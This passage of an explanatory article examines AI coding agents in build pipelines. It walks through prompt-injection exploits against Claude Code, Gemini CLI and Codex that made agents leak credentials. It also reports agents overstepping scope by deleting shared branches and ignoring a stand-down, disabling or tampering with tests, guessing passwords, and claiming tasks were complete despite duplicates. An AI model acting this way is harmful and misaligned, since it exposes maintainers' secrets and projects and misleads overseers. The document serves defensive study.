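RyotaK reproduces the default workflow that projects get when they set up the action. It grants read permission for code, pull requests, issues and pipeline results, plus `id-token: write`. Anyone who steals the credentials for requesting the signed statement can repeat the exchange and obtain the write token, although a maintainer could easily take this for a read-only job.

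An attacker first has to get past the action's check for write permission. RyotaK found that the check accepted every GitHub App, whatever its permissions. Anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue in any public repository, but the developers presumably assumed that a project's administrators had installed any App that acted there. One of the action's two modes also checked that a human had started it, but the mode in which the workflow's author supplies the prompt did not.

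RyotaK used Anthropic's triage workflow as his example. The agent could read credentials on the runner and was allowed to edit issues, so hostile text could lead it to copy the credentials into a public issue. His post includes pictures of an issue where Claude had done this and of a test commit he made by exploiting the flaw.

Anthropic used a similar workflow in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker who took over that repository could have altered the action, and RyotaK concludes that the change would have reached every project that uses it. He does not report having done this. A project that had pinned the action to a specific commit would not have received the altered code automatically.

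The second route he found needed no App. Anthropic's example triage workflow admitted all users and gave its agent write access to issues. An outsider could obtain the triage agent's token, wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help, and edit that issue before the default workflow's agent fetched it. The default workflow's agent would accept the issue because a trusted person had opened it, and its job could obtain the write token. This is how the second row of the labelling table can lead to the third.

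Anthropic fixed the App bypass within four days of RyotaK's report on 12 January 2026. Work on the other problems continued until April. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the triggering event, and it no longer publishes a summary of the agent's work by default. Anthropic also removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

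RyotaK still advises against admitting all users, even when the agent has no obvious way to send data out. He has reported around 50 ways to get Claude Code to run commands that its permission system should have blocked. Not all of them apply to pipelines, but the number is a good reason to assume that the agent's own restrictions will sometimes fail when deciding which credentials a job gets.

### Novee's findings on three vendors

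Elad Meged of Novee Security, which uses AI agents for security testing, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. The disclosures came in late July, and the complete attacks were presented at the Black Hat security conference in August (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). The table draws on Arent's notes from the talk.

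| Vendor | What the harness treated as safe | How the protection failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Certain commands and websites, which needed no approval | Some commands did more than the checks recognised, and secrets could escape through public outputs | Three rounds of fixes over about three months |
| Google | An agent process from which it had removed the secrets, and a list of permitted commands | Another process on the same machine still held the secrets, and the list did not limit what ran | A new trust model for Gemini CLI |
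| OpenAI | A first stage that only classified the issue | It could leave an instruction file for a second stage that held a token | Separate jobs with separate copies of the code |

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input, and that the Google flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions and passed them from one stage to the next, and that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism. A harness approves a command because the command is read-only, then publishes the output because publishing is the default. Meged considers neither decision wrong on its own.

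The OpenAI case supports his argument best. The workflow's designers had expected hostile text in the first stage and kept the token out of that stage. An ordinary program then correctly checked the classification before the second stage began. But both stages used the same folder, and the harness in the second stage loaded whatever instruction file it found there. OpenAI could repair the workflow by separating the stages, without making the model better at recognising hostile text.

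Other parts of the findings are ordinary mistakes. Help Net Security reports that in Google's case, a restriction the operator had configured was not enforced when commands ran. That is a defect in one component, even if the rest of the design is reasonable. One of the Anthropic attacks depended on two lists of commands that should have matched. The harness automatically approved some commands for reading files but did not confine all of them to the project's folder. Publishing the results then turned this error into a leak, so Meged's explanation covers half of the attack.

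He also understates the model's role. Each attack worked only because the model followed the hostile text, and in GitInject the newest Claude and GPT models refused instructions that earlier ones obeyed. His argument is stronger as advice about what to fix, because a vendor can test whether a job holds a token but cannot guarantee that its model will always refuse.

Anthropic's repeated fixes also fit Meged's account, but they don't establish that a single design fault lay behind the holes, because a large program with many separate bugs would produce the same history. Each patch closed the reported hole, and Meged then found another way to get the secrets out. By the last round, he could do so without the agent sending anything to a server the attacker controlled.

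The number of exposed projects is less clear. Help Net Security says that any organisation running one of these agents with its default settings faces the same risk, but neither it nor Arent explains how an outsider got past Claude Code Action's default check for write permission. A maintainer might have to mention the agent on the malicious issue, as in some of Guan's Comment and Control attacks, or the repository might have let anyone trigger the agent. Google's triage workflow had no such barrier because it ran on every new issue.

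Meged recommends that teams trace every way a later stage with different privileges uses the agent's output or anything else the agent can change. At Cline, this would have meant checking a cache that the triage workflow did not reference.

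## Vague instructions and actions beyond the task

An agent can also harm a project without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work within a repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

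Deleting the shared branches was an over-scope action, which means the agent went beyond the objects or changes the instruction called for, with no attacker involved. Anthropic distinguishes two causes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) puts failures without an attacker in a separate category, "no-adversary autonomous action".

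### Ambiguity, underspecification and disobedience

An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings. If a maintainer tells a release agent to "undo the last change", the agent could revert the latest commit or the latest merged pull request, which may contain a dozen commits.

An underspecified instruction leaves out a detail the agent needs. For example, "Delete expired build artifacts" doesn't specify how old an artifact must be to count as expired.

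An agent can also disobey a clear instruction. If a maintainer tells it to repair a failing build without weakening the tests, it might still disable the failing test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found agents disabling tests this way when they could not edit the faulty code.

A maintainer can fix an ambiguous instruction by rewording it and an underspecified one by adding the missing detail, but better wording does little to stop an agent from ignoring a clear rule. Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction underspecified when a phrase such as "the old one" matches several objects. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how well coding agents ask questions, counts removing a task's whole goal as a kind of ambiguity.

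One incident can involve more than one of these failures. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the ambiguous word "continue" as permission to install software, despite an explicit instruction to stand down. It moved from changes within one project to system-wide changes, then attempted operations reserved for an administrator. A researcher noticed and told it to stop.

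### Runs with nobody to ask

That agent stopped because somebody was watching. When a timer starts a pipeline run at night, the agent has nobody to ask about a missing detail. It can guess and act, stop without finishing the task, or leave a plan or a question for someone to read later.

The runner doesn't wait for a reply when an agent posts a question, so a later run has to pick up the answer. On a public issue, that run also has to check that a maintainer wrote it.

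In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions and blocks those that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. If it is running without a user interface, as in a pipeline, it ends the process instead. This prevents further bad guesses about what the user wants, but may leave the task half done.

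The checking model can also misread a vague request. In Anthropic's tests it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. It usually identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent, for example by reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Auto mode, which includes this check, became the default on several subscription plans, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that it stayed optional on the API for the time being. Pipelines that use a Claude API key therefore did not get the check automatically.

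### How often agents guess

In a paper published in July 2026, Ji and colleagues tested how agents respond to vague but harmless instructions. They built 69 families of tasks from DevOps (releasing and running software), each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. In one family, the agent is told to delete stale branches. In others, it is told to remove an expired build artifact or silence an alert.

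The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand for each family, then substituted phrases to produce 31 variants. They varied three things:

- **Intent clarity**, at four levels, is how explicitly the instruction states the action and its setting.
- **Target certainty**, at four levels, runs from a unique name to a phrase such as "the stale config" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, at two levels, is whether the instruction places the action on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread.

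This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same within a family. Five combinations of harness and model ran the prompts in isolated containers, with confirmation requests switched off. A program then compared each result with a list of what the agent should and should not have changed.

A run counts as a Safe Success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended target and did nothing more. It counts as Wrong Target if the agent acted on a different target, and as OverScope if the agent did more than the task required, such as using a needlessly broad command on the right target. A run can be both Wrong Target and OverScope. The table gives percentages of all scored runs.

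| Harness and model | Safe Success | OverScope | Wrong Target | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 31.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 31.0 | 20.3 | 10.5 | 25.7 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code, claude-haiku-4.5 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 13.1 | 44.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, claude-haiku-4.5 | 19.8 | 26.0 | 15.8 | 38.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
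| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 31.4 | 24.3 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.2 |

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract overstates the problem by giving the higher range as a share of all runs.

DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs, so it had both the most safe successes and the most violations. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

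An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, Safe Success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% at the vaguest level. Part of that fall comes from the test's design, since an agent choosing among several matching objects can be right only by luck. It is more telling that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs at the vaguest level, compared with 70.9% at the clearest.

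Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering Safe Success from 50.9% to 29.4% among runs where the agent acted. An agent can often work out what a vague verb means if only one object fits it. Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted (65.5% of contained cases and 64.0% of shared ones). But these cases differed only in wording, so an agent that inspected its environment would have found the same thing in both.

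### Asking, refusing and deferring

Agents almost never refused outright. When they did not act, they mostly asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run. A language model classified these outcomes, and a human checker agreed with it in 85 of 100 cases.

The harness affected how often an agent asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it deferred more often. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness offers asking as an explicit tool.

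Agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain. An agent that sees three matching branches can ask which one to use, but an agent given a vague goal has less to ask about. With Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs that ended in a question reached 63.1% at the third level of unclear intent, then dropped to 49.6% at the fourth. In a pipeline, a question helps only if the workflow posts it where a maintainer will see it.

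### Bounded objects and shared controls

The type of task also mattered. Some tasks change a single object, such as an issue, a branch or a build file. Others change a shared control system, such as traffic-routing rules or alert settings, where one edit can affect many services.

In the seven task groups built around bounded objects, OverScope rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. They were higher for deployment and traffic (59.8%) and for infrastructure and monitoring (77.2%). The last figure is rough because the paper lists seven task families in that group but mentions only three in its discussion of limitations.

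Triage and review agents are in the safer group because they mostly work on bounded objects. A project can lose that advantage by attaching automation to those objects, such as a workflow that merges any pull request with a certain label.

### How far the rates apply

None of the three models is among the strongest available. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and *RealSWE* (2026) places even DeepSeek V4 Pro outside its leading group, which includes GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. The rates therefore can't be applied to current flagship models. They are more relevant to a project that runs a cheap model on every new issue.

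The prompts are also artificial, because phrase substitution deliberately removes clues that a real request might keep. For example, the history behind a maintainer's request may show which branch "the old one" means. People do leave details out, though, and *RealSWE* suggests that they may not realise a detail matters or may not have decided what they want. Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower-bound stress test, but deliberately vague prompts could just as easily make the rates higher than in ordinary work.

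### Newer work on when to ask

Stronger models also depend on getting the missing details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents incomplete requests based on 100 real freelance software jobs and let them question a simulated client before building. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking questions and 75% when the model received the full requirements at the start. After asking questions, GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the nine models tested, at 67%.

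The instructions in that test told the agents to clarify important details, so the scores don't measure whether they would have asked unprompted. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) let agents decide whether to ask, and hid the gaps in the information so that they emerged only during the work. Every frontier model tested did far worse than it did with full information. Some agents never noticed that information was missing, while others recognised their uncertainty but still made mistakes.

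Asking more questions may not solve the problem, especially if each one has to wait for another pipeline run. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Chen and colleagues put eight models in situations that only outside help could resolve, such as a bug in source files the agent wasn't allowed to edit. The agents had seen enough to recognise the obstacle after about 7.5 steps, then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. About a third continued to the 80-step limit, and some guessed passwords or tampered with tests.

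Giving the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests after the obstacle was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already end a run by marking their work as unverified, so the improvement came from making a request for help an explicit option. However, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes handed over tasks that a retry would have solved, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

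### Rewriting "clean up old branches"

Every part of Anthropic's example is ambiguous. "Clean up" probably means delete, but it could mean archive. "Old" could describe a branch without recent commits or one whose work is already in the main code. "Branches" could mean the copies on one machine or on the server. A runner's local copies disappear when the job ends, so an agent in a pipeline has good reason to assume the server copies are meant, which is the more harmful reading.

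A maintainer could give a weekly job this instruction instead:

> In this GitHub repository, delete each branch whose name begins with `bot/` and whose pull request merged into `main` more than 90 days ago. Change nothing else. If more than ten branches qualify, delete none and list them in the run summary. Never delete a protected branch, a branch with an open pull request, or a branch with commits newer than the merge. If you cannot confirm all of this for a branch, keep it and give the reason in the summary.

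The rule relies on GitHub's record of the pull request because Git doesn't always show that a branch has merged. Some projects combine a branch's commits into one new commit when they merge, and Git then doesn't show the original commits as merged.

| Addition | Wrong action it excludes | What still needs a limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Target: merged `bot/` branches, over 90 days | Deleting a colleague's unfinished work because it has been idle for months | The agent may misread a name or date, so code should check both |
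| Scope: this repository, branches only | Deleting release tags, closing issues or tidying other repositories | The token should cover one repository and give no write access to issues |
| Limit: ten or none | Deleting hundreds of branches after too broad a match | The agent may miscount, and a second run starts a new count |
| Exceptions | Deleting a release branch that the project protects, or work added after the merge | Branch protection can refuse the first deletion, and code can check for the second |
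| When unsure: keep and report | Guessing when the record is incomplete | An agent that is confident but wrong never applies this rule |

The token alone can't restrict the agent to `bot/` branches. GitHub uses the same write permission for deleting branches and pushing code, so an agent that can delete `bot/` branches directly can also change other unprotected branches.

Agents stay within their task more often when their instructions state what they are allowed to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 76 harmless tasks, with and without such a statement. Removing it raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The paper treats this effect as a flaw in tests that state the limits, because the agent no longer has to infer them. The same effect gives maintainers a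 reason to state the limits in their instructions.

The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. The 76 tasks were hand-picked, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks. The harness made a larger difference. On a broader set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, with permission checks turned off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. These rates are probably somewhat high, since human reviewers disagreed with about a quarter of the violations they sampled. OpenHands' approach also won't work in a pipeline unless someone is available to answer.

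The rewritten instruction leaves little for a model to decide, so a short script could apply the name, date and exceptions the same way every week. The project could then use the agent only to explain why the script left certain branches alone.

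## Actions repeated after an unclear result

An agent can understand an instruction correctly and still carry it out twice. Repeating the branch clean-up rule above does no harm, because deleting a branch that is already gone changes nothing. But if the same job also posts a comment listing the branches it deleted, repeating it leaves two comments.

Deleting a branch is idempotent, meaning that the result is the same whether the agent does it once or several times. Setting the label `bug` on an issue is also idempotent, since the issue either has the label or doesn't. Posting a comment is not idempotent, because every request adds another comment.

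*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) defines a duplicate effect as two attempts at one logical operation that both take effect. This is one of three mistakes an agent can make when it doesn't know whether an action worked. If it assumes success, a required change may be missing. If it tries to undo the action, it may reverse something that never happened, such as refunding a payment that did not go through. If it tries again, it may make the same change twice. A language model may also word its second attempt differently, leaving the project with two announcements of one release that don't match.

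### How a timeout leads to a second write

Suppose an agent has to announce a release in a comment.

1. The agent asks the service to post the comment.
2. The service posts it, but the connection breaks before the confirmation gets back.
3. The harness gives the model a timeout error. The model would have received the same error if the request had never arrived.
4. The model takes the error for a failure and requests the comment again.
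5. The service posts a second comment, because nothing connects the second request with the first.

A careful agent checks whether its comment was posted before sending it again. This works if the list it checks is up to date. But some services take minutes to show a new entry in a list or search, so an agent that checks during that time finds nothing and posts again.

Checking can fail even when the list is accurate, because the first request may still be waiting for the service to process it. Li (2026) calls this a late commit in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* and gives an example from a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement, received a timeout, listed the recent posts and published the announcement again. It then opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. The first request took effect 90 seconds after the model sent it, so the release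 was announced twice.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a write times out, the service can't recognise a repeated request, and new entries take time λ to become visible. The request may have been lost, or it may take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* when the request is lost must resend it by then. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent observes the same things in both cases up to time *T*, so it also resends a request that was only delayed, and the write takes effect twice.

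An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, Δ. It can then wait Δ + λ after the original request before checking. Li notes that few services document a maximum delay.

### The exactly-once study

Engineers call the goal "exactly once", meaning that every required action happens and none happens twice. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, tested whether achieving this depends mainly on the model, the harness or the design of the tools. He built a simulation called Limbo with six services, for social posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release or deploying a new version first to a test environment and then to production.

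Limbo introduced twelve kinds of fault. Some were timeouts or server errors in which the write sometimes still took effect. Others were late commits, batches that stopped halfway, and single requests that the network delivered twice. A program compared each outcome with a ledger of every change. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate effect when the original write had already taken effect or would later. The first results column combines lost confirmations, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, where an immediate check could reveal what had happened.

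| Model | A check could settle it | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs. The other eight models produced duplicates in 38% of these runs overall. The rate was 11% where a check could show whether the first attempt had worked and 66% where it could not.

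The strongest models almost always check before they repeat a write. This protects them when a confirmation is lost but does little when the write commits late. When a write is redelivered, the service reports success, so the agent gets no warning and the rate of duplicate writes is nearly the same for most models.

Li calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation that his statistical model explained. When a check could resolve the unclear result, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% of that variation and tool design for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, tool design accounted for 81% and the choice of AI model for 8%.

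The choice of harness made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% in a minimal harness. Li gave them all the same introductory instructions and limited their tools, which removed some of their usual differences. A harness can still make things worse. When Li added a layer that silently resent failed requests, as many software libraries do, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

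*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports far fewer duplicate actions when software checks whether an earlier attempt took effect before letting the agent retry. Li tested a similar check and found little benefit for strong models, which already check on their own. Claude Opus 5.5 acted exactly once in 77% of runs, with or without the added check.

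Agents sometimes did worse when they could check whether a write had succeeded. They duplicated 13% of writes they could not check, 28% of those they could look up in an accurate list, and 31% of those they could look up only in a delayed list. When they could not check, the strongest models usually asked a simulated operator, who always answered truthfully, but an unattended pipeline has no operator to ask.

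Waiting worked when the delay was short and predictable. When late commits always took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs in which the action happened exactly once to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, an hour's wait achieved only 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

Agents rarely reported the problem. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent's final report listed the task as completed, and in 80% it also flagged no action as uncertain. A maintainer who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second announcement.

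### The effect of one sentence

Every task in Limbo ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Li removed that instruction for six models and repeated the same tasks with the same faults.

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A check could settle it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The sentence therefore made agents more careful. When a check could show whether the action had succeeded, most of the benefit was in the weaker models, whose duplicate rate was 29% with the sentence and 51% without it. The stronger models went from 4% to 7%.

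This is good evidence that a maintainer should include such a sentence, especially when a cheap model does the work. But written instructions can't prevent every repeated action. They can get an agent to check or ask for help, but an agent that checks won't find a request the service hasn't processed yet. In redelivery, the agent follows the instruction, sends one request and receives one confirmation. The network then delivers a second copy, which the instruction can't prevent.

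Facts about the service may prevent more duplicates than warnings do. In a smaller comparison of 216 matched runs, Li removed the statements about how long new entries took to appear, and duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates, which were at 24%.

Reassuring the model can make duplicate actions more likely. One of Li's safeguards included a message that the harness would verify an earlier attempt before allowing an identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs with a late commit instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The harness did run the check, but like the model, it could not detect the pending request.

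### Operation identifiers

An operation identifier, also called an idempotency key, lets a service recognise a repeated request. Suppose a release job has to announce version 2.4.0 of a program called `app`. Before the agent starts, ordinary code builds the identifier `app/announce/2.4.0` from the project, the action and the version.

1. The harness sends the announcement with this identifier.
2. The service publishes the announcement and records the identifier, but the confirmation gets lost.
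3. The agent tries again. The action and version are the same, so the harness attaches the same identifier.
4. The service recognises the identifier, publishes nothing new and returns the original result.

If the first request is still pending at step 4, the service carries out only one of the two requests. The agent no longer has to find out what happened to the first request before retrying.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied this choice with four simulated software tasks: starting a CI workflow, opening an issue, creating a release and posting a review comment. In each task, a call had timed out and a lookup had found nothing. This evidence fitted three situations, and the table shows the total number of times the action would happen in each.

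| Agent's choice | The first request failed | It is still pending | It worked, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different identifier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first choice is correct in every situation, and only if the service honours identifiers and keeps them long enough, which in this test meant 24 hours.

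Li found that agents readily use identifiers when services accept them. In the original version of Limbo, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted identifiers. When he made all eleven accept them, agents attached an identifier in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% with late commits and from 74% to 7% with redelivery.

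The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed identifiers. After a late commit, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no identifier, 68% did. In two other cases the model made up a new identifier, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates. The model may have meant the suffix to mark a second attempt, but the service treated the new identifier as a different operation.

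A confusing label can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues told the models which identifier belonged to the original request, and in some trials also displayed one that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct identifier in 10 of 40 trials when the wrong one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The experiment ran with reasoning switched off and allowed only one decision per task, so Luna might do better in ordinary use. Still, if the harness supplies the identifier itself, the retry doesn't depend on how the model interprets a label.

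A project can't tell from an identifier whether the work is finished. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted a test system mid-action and then restarted it or repeated the requests. With identifiers assigned by the software and a lasting record of each action, the system produced no duplicates in 200 trials, while three simpler designs produced 117 each. But when Xu switched off the step that asks the target service what happened, the outcome was left unresolved after all 100 crashes that followed a successful write, though there were still no duplicates. The full system handled actions at about a seventh of the simplest design's rate, but this slowdown would matter little to a release job that makes a few writes. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

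### Harm that a search for repeats misses

Agents can also repeat actions when nothing is wrong with the network. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write short programs containing several actions. If a mistake in the code makes the third action fail, the first two have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and may run all three again. In a release job, an agent could create the draft release and upload the files twice if its program failed at the announcement step.

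The researchers used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications such as shopping and email. They sampled 200 cases in which a program had apparently failed partway through, and confirmed from the databases that 145 of the programs had left some of their work done. They could determine the outcome in 143 of these cases. In 30, the agent's recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for their sampling method, they estimate the rate of such harm at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

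Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect. Four destroyed something unrelated to the task, such as by emptying a shopping cart that already had items in it. The other six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product the user had not asked for. An automatic check for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the full sample but only 41% of all the harm. It can't detect a first deletion or a first wrong order, because neither repeats an earlier call.

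Some repeats are also necessary. If an agent empties a cart and the shop then rejects its order, the agent has to add the same product again before it can place another order. A review agent may need to post "Tests passed" twice on one pull request, once for each of two commits. If identifiers were built only from the comment text, both comments would have the same one and the second would be treated as a duplicate. Including the commit in the identifier would distinguish them.

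Trofimov and Novikov worked out which past actions a rule based on identical calls would have matched. Depending on how strictly they defined "identical", the rule would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, 23 of which involved no harm, it would also have matched actions that the task required. Software can't determine from a call's content alone whether the agent is repeating an old operation or starting a new one.

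The researchers also ran a small pilot in which the model supplied the identifiers. They replayed 17 selected episodes up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, continue. Without identifiers, the model caused harm in six episodes. When a wrapper returned the stored result for any repeated identifier, the model caused harm in five, but it also sent many requests that bypassed the wrapper. When the researchers also blocked those requests, the model caused harm in seven. These small differences could easily be due to chance.

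The wrapper worked when the model reused an identifier, but the model kept issuing new identifiers for the same operation. In another version of the test, the researchers assigned identifiers to the calls that had already run. The wrapper stopped three repeats of completed work, but each time the model bypassed it by using a new identifier.

This looks much worse than Li's result, where only two retries used a changed identifier. But Li tested stronger models, and his agents usually had to resend a single call, whereas gpt-oss-20b had to recognise the same operation inside a program it was rewriting. Trofimov and Novikov also cite a test by other researchers in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries. How often this happens depends on the setting. A project can avoid the problem by having ordinary code assign the identifier based on the action's purpose, as in the release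 example.

### Agents stuck in loops

An agent can also repeat itself many times. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) studies coding agents that thousands of developers at Meta use in their editors. It defines an infinite loop as a cycle of repetitive actions or reasoning that makes little or no progress. Typical signs are three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row, or repeated edits to one file.

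A classifier found loops in 5.21% of about 43,000 sessions recorded over five weeks. The rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for Claude Opus 4.5, even though Opus was better at following instructions. These figures are approximate because the classifier was a language model and only 80% of its detections had to be correct. Both Claude models are now about a year old.

The researchers then added a second model, called Wink, that watched the agent and sent it corrections. For the category of problems that includes loops, agents recovered in 94% of the sessions that needed one correction and in 74% of those that needed several. Another language model judged whether the agent had recovered, looking only at the next 15 steps.

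An agent can loop without duplicating any effects, as when it reads the same file ten times, which wastes money but changes nothing. It can also publish the same announcement twice without appearing stuck, especially if it checks the list of announcements in between. A detector that triggers only after three similar calls in a row would miss that duplicate.

Repeated calls can also be useful, for example when an agent is waiting for a build to finish. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?* suggests asking whether anything has changed since the last attempt. It makes sense to retry after a temporary server error, but not to send the same invalid request 20 times. The guide adds that vague goals make loops worse because they leave the agent without a clear point at which to stop.

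### From these tests to build pipelines

None of these studies ran agents in a CI pipeline. Li, Xu, and Liu and colleagues used simulated services, though some of the tasks were close to pipeline work. The recovery study used simulated consumer applications, and almost all of its confirmed cases involved shopping. Wink covered real programming work, but a developer was present and could step in.

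The reasoning about timeouts also applies to pipelines, because an agent on a runner sends its changes over a network. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* warns that GitHub ends any API request that takes more than 10 seconds and returns a timeout with the message "Server Error". It suggests trying again later but doesn't explain whether a write may already have taken effect. GitHub's *Incident with API Requests* (2026) describes nine minutes on 11 March when server errors reached about 5% of requests and some parts of the service kept timing out.

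The duplicate rates don't carry over in the same way, because Li introduced a fault into every run he counted. His 58% for late commits is the chance of a duplicate once a late commit has happened. Nobody appears to have measured how often late commits happen on GitHub. If they are rare, most projects will seldom see a duplicate from this cause, though a project that runs agents on thousands of issues has many more chances to see one.

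GitHub rejects a new resource if it reuses a value that must be unique, such as a label's name, so repeating an attempt to create a label does no harm. A comment has no unique name, so a repeated attempt can post a duplicate. An agent can look for its earlier comment first, but most lists return only the first 30 results unless it asks for more, so on a busy issue it could miss the comment and post another.

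Recovering from a crash is also harder in a pipeline. Xu's system could recover because its record of past actions survived. When a temporary runner shuts down, that record is lost unless the workflow saves it elsewhere, and the next run has no record of which announcements the last one sent.

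## Actions repeated across runs

An agent can also post the same comment several times when no request fails and every run follows its instructions correctly. Ordinary events, such as edits and comments, can trigger the same instruction again, and so can the agent's own output. Two runs can overlap, so that each acts on what it read before the other made its change.

### One missing detail, six requests

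Suppose a maintainer writes "If the issue has no steps to reproduce, ask for them" and sets the workflow to run whenever someone opens, edits or comments on an issue. A user reports a crash without giving the steps, then edits the issue twice to fix typos. Three other people comment that they have the same problem. These events start six runs, and the steps are missing each time, so the agent may ask for them six times.

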